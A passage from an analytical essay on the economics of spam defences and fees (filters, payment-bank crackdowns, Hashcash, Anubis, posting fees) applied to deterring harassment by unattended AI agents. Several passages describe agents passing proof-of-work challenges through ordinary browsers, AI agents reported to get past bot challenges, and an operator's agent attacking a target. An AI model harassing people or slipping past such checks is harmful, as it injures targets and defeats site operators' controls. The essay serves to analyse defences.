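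Filters examine the messages that get past the blocklists. When many users mark a message as spam, the provider can look for the same words or links in everyone else's mail. Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see what would arrive. About seven in every 100,000 pharmacy messages reached the inbox at Gmail, two at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through 131 in 100,000. Many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective defence. These results cover one campaign over a few weeks.

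Sender authentication lets a mail server check that a message comes from the domain it names. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, or a key for checking a signature on each message. Spammers can pass these checks by using their own domains, so authentication doesn't show that anyone wants the message. But it makes it harder for them to exploit another domain's reputation, and complaints then count against the domain that sent the mail.

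The largest providers have built on this with rules for bulk senders. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them, make marketing emails easy to unsubscribe from, and keep the share users report as spam below 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. It also says Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, though Google itself decides what counts as spam.

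Shutting down botnets reduced the amount of spam sent. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a post on Conversable Economist, quotes Rao and Reiley's account of Rustock, a botnet of over a million computers that could send 30 billion messages a day. In March 2011, Microsoft, Pfizer, a security company and university researchers located the servers that controlled it and seized them under court orders. At about that time, worldwide spam fell by a third and all email traffic by a quarter, which implies that spam had made up about three quarters of email. The security company Kaspersky put spam's share of email at 47% in 2024.

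None of these defences charges the sender for each message. Computing puzzles and email postage would have raised c directly, and anti-spam laws were meant to raise the expected penalty, p·F. A filter can have a similar economic effect to a charge. If it stops 99 of every 100 messages, each message sent is worth, on average, a hundredth of what it was, and a spammer who was just breaking even must cut the cost of sending by the same factor to keep doing so.

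But recipients and their providers pay for this protection. Rao and Reiley estimate that without it people would receive 100 times as much spam, at a cost of over $1 trillion a year. They caution against taking this figure literally, since few people would keep using email. Gans sees the $8 billion to $20 billion a year that spam costs as the price of a system that lets strangers write to anyone, and wonders whether it is worth paying.

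### The banks behind the shops

The means of collecting customers' money turned out to be the hardest part of a merchant's business to replace. Levchenko and colleagues gathered nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and grouped the linked shops by affiliate program. They attempted 120 test purchases with prepaid Visa cards, using a different card number for each order so they could trace the payment. They obtained transaction records for 76 purchases, and only 13 banks had received the money.

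When the researchers weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the goods. The Azerbaijani bank alone accounted for over 60%. Other parts of the business were often concentrated too. For example, a single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses. But a merchant who lost an address could replace it for under a dollar, and thousands of companies rented out web servers. A new account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, few banks wanted such customers, and the account providers kept back part of the revenue in case of trouble.

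Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to the banks on a regularly updated list. A few test purchases would keep the list current, and the American banks could update it faster than merchants could open new accounts. Virus Bulletin welcomed the finding in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), but cautioned that much spam sells nothing directly and that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

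Card networks acted mostly on complaints from the companies whose brands the merchants were copying. According to Krebs on Security (2012), the networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. A brand owner could make a test purchase and complain to Visa, which would warn the merchant's bank that it might face a fine. Visa also tightened its rules in June 2011 by naming online pharmacies as high-risk and raising its fines.

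McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked what happened to 25 pharmacy programs and 15 that sold pirated software. Over about two years they completed 429 purchases, and they also obtained data on roughly 170 complaints. With few exceptions, a merchant account fell out of use within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then looked at what happened the next time they tried to buy from the same program:

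| Next purchase | After an account closed without a complaint (185 accounts) | After an account closed following a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints therefore forced merchants to change banks much more often, but barely increased the chance that they would stop taking payments. The results differed between the two trades. Among software sellers, no further purchase succeeded after 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints made no visible difference. These numbers are small, but what the merchants told their affiliates supports the same conclusion. One large software company had complained about every new account the pirates opened, until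 even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to take them. A participant in a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software, wrote that "The sun is setting on the OEM era", and a week later that all the affiliate programs had closed.

The pharmacies survived, but staying in business became harder. A merchant who changed banks could lose more than $1 million that the old bank had held back. Some pharmacies began asking new customers for identity documents to keep out test purchasers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. According to McCoy (2016), payment processors working for counterfeiters had built systems to screen out test purchases. The card networks were not always keen to keep up the pressure. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte*, an investigation into consumer scams, reported that Visa and Mastercard almost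 never cut off banks that handled fraudulent payments.

Rao and Reiley also discuss the more aggressive idea of placing large numbers of fake orders with shops that advertise through spam. The shops would waste money on orders they couldn't complete, and their banks might raise their fees. Rao and Reiley acknowledge that fake orders would sometimes swamp an honest shop by mistake. A similar measure against harassment would carry a bigger risk, because an attacker could trigger it against the target by accusing them of harassment.

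### What a message is worth to someone with a grudge

The payment campaign worked on people who wanted money, and so would a charge for sending. Rao and Reiley use a rounded figure of 345 million messages for the Storm campaign. With 28 sales and a commission of $50 on each, the average gain from one message is

(28 / 345,000,000) × $50 ≈ $0.000004

which is a break-even cost of about $4 per million messages. Dividing the whole industry's $200 million by the 33 trillion messages it sent in a year gives about $6 per million. The two results are not fully independent, since Rao and Reiley drew on the infiltration studies, but the second shows that the Storm campaign was not wildly unusual. A charge of a hundredth of a cent per message would have been 25 times what the campaign could bear. Someone who sends 40 emails a day would have paid about $1.50 a year.

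Now take someone who would pay $20 to hurt a particular person and is sure that one message will do it. That message is worth five million times as much to them as a spam message is to a spammer, and the charge of a hundredth of a cent is a 200,000th of what they would pay. The advantage shrinks if they are less sure of success, but it remains large:

| Sender | Chance that one message succeeds | Value of success | Break-even cost per message | Break-even cost if a new filter stops 99% |
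|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy spammer | About 1 in 12 million | $50 | $0.000004 | $0.00000004 |
| Grudge-holder who is sure of success | 1 in 1 | $20 | $20 | 20 cents |
| Grudge-holder with poor odds | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | 2 cents | 0.02 cents |

The spammer's chance of success already reflects the filters of 2008, so the last column shows the effect of adding another filter. Even if the Storm study understated the response to spam tenfold, a confident grudge-holder would still pay 500,000 times more per message than a spammer. The calculation does exaggerate what a grudge-holder would pay for many messages. A second message is worth less to someone who has already done the damage, so nobody would pay $20 million to send a million of them.

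The externality ratio does not reflect this difference. In the worked example, a single attack cost the target and the moderators $825. If it was worth $20 to the attacker, the ratio is about 41 to 1, within the range of the estimates for spam. The ratio measures how much everyone else would gain if the activity stopped, but not how large a charge would stop it.

A grudge-holder also has no customers, so there is no bank account taking their payments that could be closed. A blackmailer does have to collect money and might be vulnerable there. For anyone else, the nearest equivalent is whatever the operator has to buy to attack. Web addresses and hosting were the parts of the spam business that merchants could replace most cheaply. Access to a language model may be harder to replace, but MJ Rathbun's operator was already using several companies' models, and an operator who runs a model on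 their own computer has no model supplier who could cut them off.

### Private messages and public pages

A filter works whatever the sender wants, because it keeps the message from reaching the target. It would stop a message from an unattended agent as readily as one from a spammer. It can also deter a grudge-holder who weighs the cost. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a private message costs $1 to research and write, and that the attack is worth $20 to the sender. If a filter stops 99% of such messages, the attack is worth only 20 cents on average and no longer pays. It would pay again if the cost fell to 8 cents, as it would after another year of falling costs.

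However, the defences against spam depend heavily on repetition. A computer gets onto a blocklist because it sends mail to many addresses, and a filter learns from thousands of people who received nearly the same text. An agent that writes ten messages a day to one person from an ordinary email account produces little of this evidence. Its messages pass authentication and fall far below the threshold of 5,000 a day. A filter would have to detect abuse from the wording alone, and would raise the kind of false alarms that Tonneau and colleagues found. Floods are easier to catch because software can detect hundreds of similar messages to one person.

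The target can choose a stricter filter than any provider would impose on everyone, and send all mail from strangers to a separate folder for a few weeks. That is reasonable for many private individuals, but harder for a journalist or an open-source maintainer, whose work depends on hearing from strangers. Filtering out threats is also a problem, because the target may need to know about a real one and show it to the police. Keeping the messages in a folder for someone else to check is therefore safer than deleting them.

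Spam filtering succeeded partly because the people who received spam were the ones who wanted it gone. A filter on a harassment target's inbox can't stop employers, clients and neighbours from reading a public page accusing them, or a licensing board from receiving a complaint. An employer checking a job applicant wants to find bad news and has no reason to install software that hides it. If the employer has an AI agent do the search, the agent may pass on the accusation in a one-line summary, and the employer may never see how flimsy the page looked.

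Search engines are the closest thing to a filter for public pages, because they decide which pages most readers find. They already rank spam sites lower, but a single page accusing one person has few of the signs that identify those sites. To decide whether to hide the page, a search engine would have to find out whether the accusation is true.

A search engine would also have to hide the page almost every time. If 20 employers look up the target over several years and the search engine hides the page from 90% of them, there is an 88% chance that at least one will see it. If it hides the page from 99%, the chance is 18%. An email provider that let 1% of spam through would leave its users with a few messages a day to delete, but the target can lose a job if a single employer believes the page.

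## Making senders compute: proof-of-work

A filter lowers the chance that a message succeeds but doesn't make it harder to send. The oldest proposal for making sending harder without charging money came from Dwork and Naor (1992). In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, they suggested that the sender's computer should have to solve a small puzzle for every message. They did not want a note between friends to cost as much as a postage stamp. Someone who writes a few emails a day would barely notice a few seconds of computing for each one, but someone sending millions would need a great many computers. Engineers now call this proof-of-work, because the sender attaches easily checked evidence that a computer has done the work.

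Dwork and Naor wanted a puzzle that takes moderate effort to solve, has an answer that is easy to check, and gives bulk senders no savings in work, so that solving a thousand puzzles takes a thousand times as long as solving one. They gave the example of a puzzle that takes 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. One candidate was finding a square root modulo a large prime number, which means finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by the prime. With a prime of 1,024 bits, every known method needed at least about 1,000 multiplications, while checking the answer took one.

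Their plan let each user keep a list of frequent correspondents who could send them mail without solving a puzzle. For bulk mail that people wanted, such as a call for papers, a central authority would hold a secret shortcut to the puzzle and charge a fee for using it.

### How Hashcash works

Adam Back came up with a similar system independently in 1997. It needs no central authority, and Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes a simplified version. Hashcash relies on a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Changing one character of the text changes the whole string, and nobody knows a quicker way to get a particular pattern than to keep trying different texts. For email, it works like this:

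1. The sender's software writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the date and a number.
2. It hashes the line and checks whether the result starts with k zero bits.
3. If not, it changes the number and tries again.
4. When a line succeeds, the software attaches it to the email.
5. The recipient's software hashes the line once, checks the zeros, the address and the date, and makes sure that it has not accepted the same line before.

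Each of the k bits has an even chance of being zero, so a line succeeds with probability 1/2^k and the search takes about 2^k tries on average. Cook (2018) points out in *What is proof-of-work?* that checking a line takes only one. With k = 20, the sender needs about a million tries, which take half a second on a computer that makes two million a second. Each extra zero bit doubles the sender's work without adding to the recipient's. The line includes the recipient's address, so the sender can't reuse it for someone else, and the date, so the recipient can eventually delete the record of old lines.

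The search depends on chance, so the time it takes varies. More than a third of searches take longer than average, and about one in 20 takes more than three times the average.

### Fast and slow computers

A puzzle that depends on processor speed is hardest on people with old or small devices. Work that took 10 seconds on a good desktop computer in 2004 could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organiser. A puzzle hard enough to slow a spammer with fast machines significantly would have made email unusable on the handheld.

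Memory-bound puzzles narrow this gap. They make the computer fetch values from unpredictable places in a large table, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory. Memory speeds differ much less between machines than processor speeds do. In 2003 Dwork, Naor and Andrew Goldberg published a puzzle of this kind that took the slowest machines only about four times as long as the fastest. But a spammer can buy the fastest machines while everyone else uses what they already own, so even a factor of four makes it harder to set a puzzle that stops spammers without burdening other senders.

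### How hard the puzzle would have to be

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) estimated that the average computer on the internet sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, which they assumed would be exempt. They used this figure to calculate headroom, which is how many times this number of emails an average user could send before reaching the limit set by the puzzle.

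They began with a spammer who buys computers. A suitable machine cost $500 and lasted about 1,000 days, which is 50 cents a day. Electricity and an internet connection brought the total to about $1. If the spammer also wanted to earn $1 a day from each machine, it would have to bring in $2. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level if puzzles made spam scarcer. At that price, $2 pays for 2,000 messages. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so a puzzle has to take

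86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds

to hold the machine to that number. The average user's 60 emails are a thirty-third of the limit. However, a puzzle that takes the spammer's fast machine 43 seconds might take a slow one four times as long, which reduces the headroom to about 8.

Later evidence suggests that a much easier puzzle would have made this spammer lose money. In the Storm study, spam broke even at a cost of $4 per million messages. At that rate, a machine costing $1 a day must send 250,000 messages a day to pay for itself. A puzzle taking a little over a third of a second per message would prevent that and leave honest users with headroom of about 1,000. This holds only if the puzzle is combined with filters as good as those of 2008.

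But spammers mostly used other people's computers, which cost them far less than $1 a day, so Laurie and Clayton also did a calculation based on the amount of spam. They assumed that spammers controlled a million machines and that the aim was to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email. Each machine could then send at most 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds (nearly six minutes) and leaves headroom of only about 4.

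The result depends heavily on the number of stolen machines. One virus in early 2004 had infected 1 in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, and the same rate worldwide would mean three million infected machines. With that many, the puzzle would have to take about 17 minutes and the headroom would fall to 1.4. If the aim were instead one spam message per 1,000 legitimate ones, each of a million stolen machines would have to be limited to 25 messages, fewer than the average honest user sends.

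Real users also differ a lot from the average. Laurie and Clayton looked at the email that about 50,000 of the provider's customers sent on one weekday. Most of them (93.5%) sent fewer than 60 messages, but 1.56% sent more than 240 and 0.62% sent more than 480. The two puzzles would therefore have stopped roughly 300 to 800 of these customers from sending all their mail. Some of them ran mailing lists, but Laurie and Clayton expected the limits to affect online businesses too.

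The burden on users looks heavier when measured hourly, because many people switch on a computer, send several emails and switch it off again, while a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night. By this measure, the puzzles would have inconvenienced between 5% and 13% of users. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a puzzle on every email was not a workable defence.

### Harder puzzles for suspicious senders

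In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) replied that proof-of-work could succeed if puzzle difficulty depended on the sender's reputation. In their example, a sender in good standing solves a 10-second puzzle for each email. If a filter flags one of the messages as spam, the next 14 each require a 350-second puzzle, after which the puzzles get shorter again.

The average cost follows from how often the filter flags a sender. Let H be the high price in seconds, L the low price, m the number of messages sent at the high price after each flag, and r the chance that the filter flags a message. In their model, the sender pays H for m messages and then sends an average of 1/r − 1 messages at L before the next flag, so the average cost per message is

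(m·H + (1/r − 1)·L) / (m + 1/r − 1)

If the filter wrongly flags one in 100 of an honest sender's messages, the sender's average computing time is (14 × 350 + 99 × 10) / 113, or about 52 seconds per message. If it flags 99% of a spammer's messages, the spammer's average is nearly the full 350 seconds. Liu and Camp got almost the same figures by simulation. The filter need not be very good at catching spam. In a version with slightly different work requirements, a filter that caught only 60% of spam still made spammers compute for an average of 348 seconds per message.

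False alarms matter more. Without them, the honest sender would spend only 10 seconds computing, so a 1% error rate accounts for most of the 52 seconds. Fifty-two seconds is longer than the 43-second puzzle that Laurie and Clayton had already found too burdensome for some users.

Liu and Camp accept that giving every sender the same puzzle fails, because a puzzle hard enough to stop spam also hinders honest people. Their alternative needs a filter that can already recognise most spam and someone to keep a record of each sender. An email provider with such a filter could block what it flags, as providers now do. The puzzle makes the filter's mistakes less harmful, because an honest sender has to wait but the message still arrives.

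Keeping the records also reduces privacy. In Penny Black, a Microsoft research project of the time, a central server would issue a ticket for each email and later confirm it to the recipient. Liu and Camp warned that this would show Microsoft who was writing to whom, including inside rival companies.

The scheme also burdens new senders. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) starts every unknown sender at the high difficulty, citing an anti-spam company's finding that over 95% of email from new internet addresses was malicious. That may be reasonable for mail servers, but it is less reasonable for a licensing board, where someone with a real grievance is often writing for the first time.

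The scheme also would not easily distinguish a harasser from anyone else. If the filter flags only one in 100 of the harasser's messages, the harasser needs the same 52 seconds of computation as an honest person whose messages are wrongly flagged at that rate. Such a low rate is plausible for a few individually written messages.

### What a puzzle would cost an agent's operator

If every message needs the 346-second puzzle and a computer still costs $1 a day, the puzzle takes 0.4% of a day. Each message then costs 0.4 cents, and a hundred hostile messages cost 40 cents.

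At the token prices assumed earlier, researching and writing the 100 messages costs more than solving the puzzles. The agent spends $1 researching the target. For each message, it then spends 1 cent rereading 5,000 tokens of notes and a quarter of a cent writing about 200 words. The research and writing come to about $2.25, and the puzzles add less than a fifth to that. If the price of AI work fell 13-fold in a year, the research and writing would cost about 17 cents. The puzzles would then cost more than that, but the operator would still pay less than 60 cents in total.

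The puzzle costs the grudge-holder a five-thousandth of the $20 they would pay to land one damaging message. The blackmailer, whose messages bring in an average of $1 each, would hardly notice the charge either. To make a message cost $20, the puzzle would have to occupy a $1-a-day computer for 20 days. Even the grudge-holder with poor odds, whose messages are worth only 2 cents each, would keep sending until the puzzle took about half an hour. At that difficulty, an honest stranger with a slow machine might wait two hours to send one email.

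A puzzle slows down a flood of messages. On one computer, solving the puzzles for 100 messages at 346 seconds each takes nearly 10 hours, which might give a moderator time to step in. Sharing the work among more computers shortens the delay, while the total cost stays at 40 cents.

Back suggested that a server could make its puzzles harder as its load increased, and a mail system might do the same when a target was getting an unusual number of messages from strangers. Suppose the puzzle started at one second and doubled after every 10 messages in a day. The first 100 messages would cost the attacker only 12 cents of computing, but the first 200 would cost about $120. This is the only version here that becomes expensive for a determined attacker, and it would cost strangers almost nothing on ordinary days. But during a flood, an honest stranger would face the same puzzle as the attacker, and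 the puzzle for the 200th message would take about six days.

A weakness of using puzzles against unattended agents is that the language model and its operator may not notice them. The email program or browser solves the puzzle automatically, so the model may never receive any text saying that sending the message required extra computation. The operator gets no itemised bill, and a slightly busier computer is unlikely to prompt them to check what the agent is doing.

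### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Proof-of-work never became common in email, but website owners have revived it since 2025 to deter crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for language models. Some crawlers send so many requests that small sites slow down or stop working. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) describes an older defence against this kind of overload, in which a server sets aside capacity for a connection only after the other computer has solved a puzzle.

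The best-known of the new tools is Anubis, free software that the programmer Xe Iaso wrote after crawlers overloaded Iaso's code server. According to 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, people downloaded it nearly 200,000 times in about the first six months after its January 2025 launch. Its users included UNESCO, the Linux desktop project GNOME and the video software project FFmpeg. The OAPEN Library, which hosts open-access academic books, also adopted it. *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB* puts automated traffic at 60 to 80% of all web requests.

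Iaso's *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* compares Anubis to Hashcash. When someone first opens a page, the site sends their browser a challenge, and the browser looks for a number that gives a hash starting with enough zero bits. The browser stores the proof in a cookie and sends it with each later request. By default, the hash must start with 16 zero bits, which takes about 65,000 tries, and the cookie lasts a week.

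Sites that use such puzzles report large improvements. Duke University Libraries' catalogue normally received about one request a second from people, but over 40 a second when crawlers brought it down. The libraries began introducing Anubis in June 2025 and noticed that their websites responded much faster. At the University of North Texas, a similar puzzle called Altcha blocked an average of 83 to 97% of traffic, according to UNT Libraries' *The Road to Joy is DAMmed* (2026). These are the sites' own observations, and the blocked traffic could include some people.

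The computing time the puzzle requires can hardly explain these results. In *Anubis* (2025), Ormandy measured about two million tries a second on a small cloud server of the kind Google offers for free. At that speed, a crawler would need about six minutes to earn a week's access to 11,508 sites, the number Ormandy used as a stand-in for all the sites running Anubis. Laurie and Clayton's harder puzzle would have taken about as much computing time for a single email.

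Symbiote and NobodyNada, two commenters on the forum Hacker News, raised a good objection to this arithmetic. Symbiote's site had received over a million requests from more than 500,000 internet addresses. A site that limits requests per address makes a crawler use many addresses, and NobodyNada pointed out that each would need its own proof. On Ormandy's server, 500,000 proofs for one site would take a little over four hours. This raises the crawler's cost, but only to 18 cents at $1 a day. Symbiote also suspected that the requests came from hacked computers, in which case the crawler's operator might not pay for the computing at all.

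According to Duke, most crawlers never attempt the puzzle because they don't run JavaScript, the programming language that browsers use. Archiveteam's *Anubis*, a page by volunteers who preserve websites, gives the same reason and adds that many crawlers that can run JavaScript lack the newer features Anubis needs. The puzzle therefore mainly tests whether a visitor is using a modern browser. Making it much easier would let in few of these crawlers, and an operator who switches to a full browser can pass the test with almost no computing.

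### Readers with slow devices

Site owners could respond by making the puzzle harder, but the wait would become a problem on slow devices first. Anubis adjusts its difficulty in steps of four bits, and each step up multiplies the work by 16. The table uses the speed of Ormandy's server and assumes that an old phone is 50 times slower.

| Zero bits | Average number of tries | Time on the server | Time on the phone | Cost to the server's operator at $1 a day |
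|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (default) | 65,536 | 0.03 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 0.00004 cents |
| 20 | 1 million | 0.5 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.0006 cents |
| 24 | 17 million | 8 seconds | 7 minutes | 0.009 cents |
| 28 | 268 million | 2 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes | 0.15 cents |

At 24 bits, someone with the old phone waits seven minutes to read a page, while a crawler's operator pays less than a hundredth of a cent. Ormandy noted that the project's forums were already full of complaints from people with limited devices.

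Some readers can't pass a proof-of-work test, however easy it is. Ormandy lost access to the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive because he was not using a desktop browser. Duke warns that people with older browsers, or with JavaScript or cookies switched off, are more likely to be blocked. The library usually answers their requests for help within five business days. Archiveteam's crawlers, which are meant to preserve the sites, also fail the test.

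Crawling has kept growing despite these defences. More than a year after its first report on the problem, LWN wrote in *An update on the scraper situation* (2026) that the traffic had reached a new high. This is compatible with the libraries' results, since individual sites can do better while the total rises. Commercial services now solve websites' challenges for a fee, and AI agents can often get past them on their own. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites tests of seven such services and six agents in which challenges were broadly ineffective.

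A puzzle like Anubis in front of a site's comment or complaint form would probably keep out simple scripts. But an AI agent using an ordinary browser would pass, because the browser does the computing.

### Puzzles that cost tokens

Another approach is to make the language model itself do the work. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) designed word puzzles that force an agent to generate a lot of text. Each puzzle is a list of clues from different subjects, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In an easy example, the answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which spell "isles". A cheaper model writes the puzzles in advance, and the website only has to compare the answer with a stored word.

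Solving the puzzles took the best models of the time up to 9.2 times as much work as making them. That ratio is small compared with Hashcash's, where the sender does about a million times as much work as the recipient at 20 zero bits. But tokens are expensive compared with hashing. A set of puzzles that made an agent write 20,000 tokens would cost 20 cents at the prices assumed earlier, or 50 times as much as the 346-second puzzle. If the price of AI fell 13-fold, the charge would drop to about 1.5 cents.

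The puzzles were also much harder for people. On a test website, an agent using a browser solved them all in two to five minutes, while human volunteers took 11 minutes to solve only some of them. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people skip the puzzles by logging in with extra identity checks. However, an agent using its operator's account could skip them too.

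## Charging money to post or to open an account

A fee is more flexible than a requirement to spend computing time. It is the same on an old phone as on a fast server, and a site can set it at one cent or $100 without making anyone wait. A fee per message is charged for every post or email. A fee per account is paid once, on joining, and the member can then post as much as the site allows. A fee for contacting strangers applies only to the first message to someone who doesn't know the sender, so friends and colleagues can write to each other for free.

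### A tax equal to the harm

Economists' standard remedy for an activity that harms others is a tax equal to the harm. A factory that must pay for its smoke damage will keep running only if its output is worth more than the damage. In the earlier example, one attack cost the target and the moderators $825. A tax of $825 on that post, and nothing on harmless ones, would stop a grudge-holder who values the attack at $100.

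A site can't charge each sender for the harm their message does, because it has to set the fee before anyone knows which messages are harmful. It could instead charge everyone the average harm per message. If one in 10,000 messages from strangers is an attack that does $825 of harm, that average is about 8 cents. Someone with a grudge would hardly notice 8 cents. But someone who writes to a software maintainer to point out a mistake may gain nothing by it, so a small fee and the bother of paying it could put them off, even if their message would have saved the maintainer an hour.

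Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, analysed a similar trade-off in advertising. In their model, the recipient can't tell which messages are worth reading without opening them. If n messages arrive and the recipient opens φ of them, each has a φ/n chance of being read. A sender who would gain π from being read therefore writes only if

(φ / n) · π > γ

where γ is the cost of sending. Raising γ drives out the senders who gain least. If the messages that earn senders the most are also the ones recipients like best, the average message improves and people open more of their mail. Anderson and de Palma also cite a result by the economist Timothy Van Zandt, in which a small tax benefits even some of the senders who pay it, because they face less competition for attention.

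This argument works for advertising because a sale usually benefits both buyer and seller. Someone with a grudge, however, gains from the target's suffering, so the messages that senders value most may include the most harmful ones. As a fee rises, people stop making idle remarks and doing minor favours long before a determined attacker gives up.

### Postage for email

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, was among those who proposed email postage in the early 2000s. Anderson and de Palma quote his suggestion of a penny or less per message, which people who send a few emails a day would barely notice. A penny is 2,500 times the most that senders of the pharmacy messages in the Storm study could have paid per message without losing money.

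Postage would not have stopped all unwanted advertising, though. In 2008 the lowest rate for bulk paper mail in the United States was 13.1 cents an item, and commercial firms paid up to 10.3 cents more. Advertisers still sent a lot of mail, and 46% of it went unopened into landfill or recycling. Paper advertising evidently earned enough to cover the postage.

Goodmail Systems, founded in 2003, offered the closest thing to email postage that anyone tried on a large scale. In February 2006, AOL and Yahoo announced that bulk senders could use its service to bypass their spam filters for between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message, according to BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*. Senders who didn't pay could still send bulk mail, subject to the filters.

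The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected that the fees would quickly add up for noncommercial mailing lists. A charity that wrote to 100,000 supporters every week would have paid between $13,000 and $52,000 a year. Charities disagreed about whether that was worthwhile, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Debate Rages Over Plan to Let Charities’ Messages Bypass Spam Filters* (2006) names the American Red Cross as one that was interested. Some organisations could not have joined even if they could pay, because Goodmail's conditions included headquarters in the United States or Canada and a year of verifiable business history. Goodmail also charged a registration fee of $199, due to rise to $399, according to BetaNews' *AOL, Yahoo to Charge Filter Bypass Fees* (2006), which lists the conditions.

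Hundreds of groups joined DearAOL.com, a coalition against the plan. BetaNews' *AOL in Spat Over Certified E-Mail 'Tax'* (2006) reported AOL's reply that the service was optional and that "e-mail tax" mischaracterised it. AOL also dropped emails that mentioned the coalition's web address, but fixed this after EFF publicised it. Whatever the cause, the blocking showed how much control over speech a company has when it decides which mail gets through. AOL and Yahoo eventually promised EFF to keep their free lists of approved senders.

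Because nobody had to pay, Goodmail could do little about spam. CircleID's *How Bad is Goodmail?* predicted at the outset that spammers would ignore it, as they had ignored every other certification scheme that took money or effort. Marshall Van Alstyne, a Boston University professor interviewed by BU Today, thought Goodmail would reduce fraudulent email but increase advertising from companies that could afford a penny. He preferred to charge only strangers and refund them if the recipient did not object.

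Four more internet providers joined, but Yahoo left in early 2010, and Goodmail closed in February 2011. Its chief executive, Daniel Dreymann, said that a takeover had collapsed at the last minute and that he "could not sustain the losses", according to Netimperative. Atkins (2011), in *Goodmail Shutting Down*, gives a more general reason. Free filters had become good enough that companies sending mail people wanted were already reaching the inbox, so a slightly better delivery rate wasn't worth the price.

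Ordinary senders did pay for text messages. When a text cost about 10 cents in the United States, Americans received far less text spam than people in China, where texting was cheaper. Ten cents is 25,000 times the break-even cost of a Storm message, so the difference is unsurprising. But the two countries also had different laws and phone companies, so price may explain only part of the difference. At 10 cents a text, fifty abusive messages would cost $5, which is little to someone with a grudge.

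### Paying to join

Some online forums charge a one-time fee to join. MetaFilter has charged $5 and Something Awful about $10. A banned member has to pay again to return, so the fee also works as a small penalty. Both forums have also had active moderators, so it is hard to know how much the fee achieved by itself.

X, formerly Twitter, tried something similar on a much larger service. From 17 October 2023, anyone opening an account on its website in New Zealand or the Philippines had to verify a phone number and then pay about $1 a year to post, reply or like. People who didn't pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts. X's *Not A Bot* (2023) lists the local prices as NZ$1.43 and ₱42.51. The company told Fortune (2023) that the charge was meant to reduce spam and bots and was "not a profit driver". It promised to share results soon, and that promise was still on its page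 about the test in July 2026.

In April 2024, X's owner, Elon Musk, proposed charging all new users a fee to post during their first three months. He called a fee the only way to curb bots, because AI could pass tests meant to detect them "with ease", as The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk proposes small fee for new X users* (2024) reported. Social Media Today doubted that this would stop organised bot operators, who could wait out the three months, and expected it to make ordinary newcomers less active.

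X had already introduced an optional charge. Twitter's blue checkmark used to identify accounts that the company had judged authentic and notable, but soon after Musk bought the company in October 2022, anyone could get one by subscribing, without proving who they were. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) recounts how someone got a checkmark for an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. The subscription price did not deter that person, and the checkmark made the hoax more believable.

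Overall bot numbers do not seem to have fallen. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) reports no drop in accounts' average bot scores by the end of 2022, and an increase for some kinds of bot, but cautions that it did not test any particular policy. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) also reports no reduction in inauthentic activity, using data up to June 2023. Accounts without a checkmark could still post, so neither study shows what a compulsory fee would do.

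Even a modest price may deter people who run fake accounts in bulk. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) examines several groups of such accounts on Twitter and identifies only 55 that had bought a checkmark. The operators of the others may have found the price too high, or they may have had no use for a checkmark.

The subscription also bought a larger audience. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), code that the company released in 2023 multiplied the ranking scores of subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. This could raise the value of success to an attacker, v, by more than the fee raises the cost, c. For example, if a free post is worth $20 to the attacker and a subscriber's post, with twice the audience, is worth $40, paying $8 for a month's subscription leaves the attacker $12 better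 off.

### Fees for submitting papers

Academic publishers have recently introduced fees in response to a flood of papers. The AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 charged $100 per submission and put the money towards supporting reviewers. It waived the fee for any paper whose authors had no other paper under submission. The conference's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) attributes the fee to the growing burden on reviewers and does not mention machine-written papers. Tiwari (2026), in *AI-generated conference submissions*, thought the fee would also deter machine-written papers.

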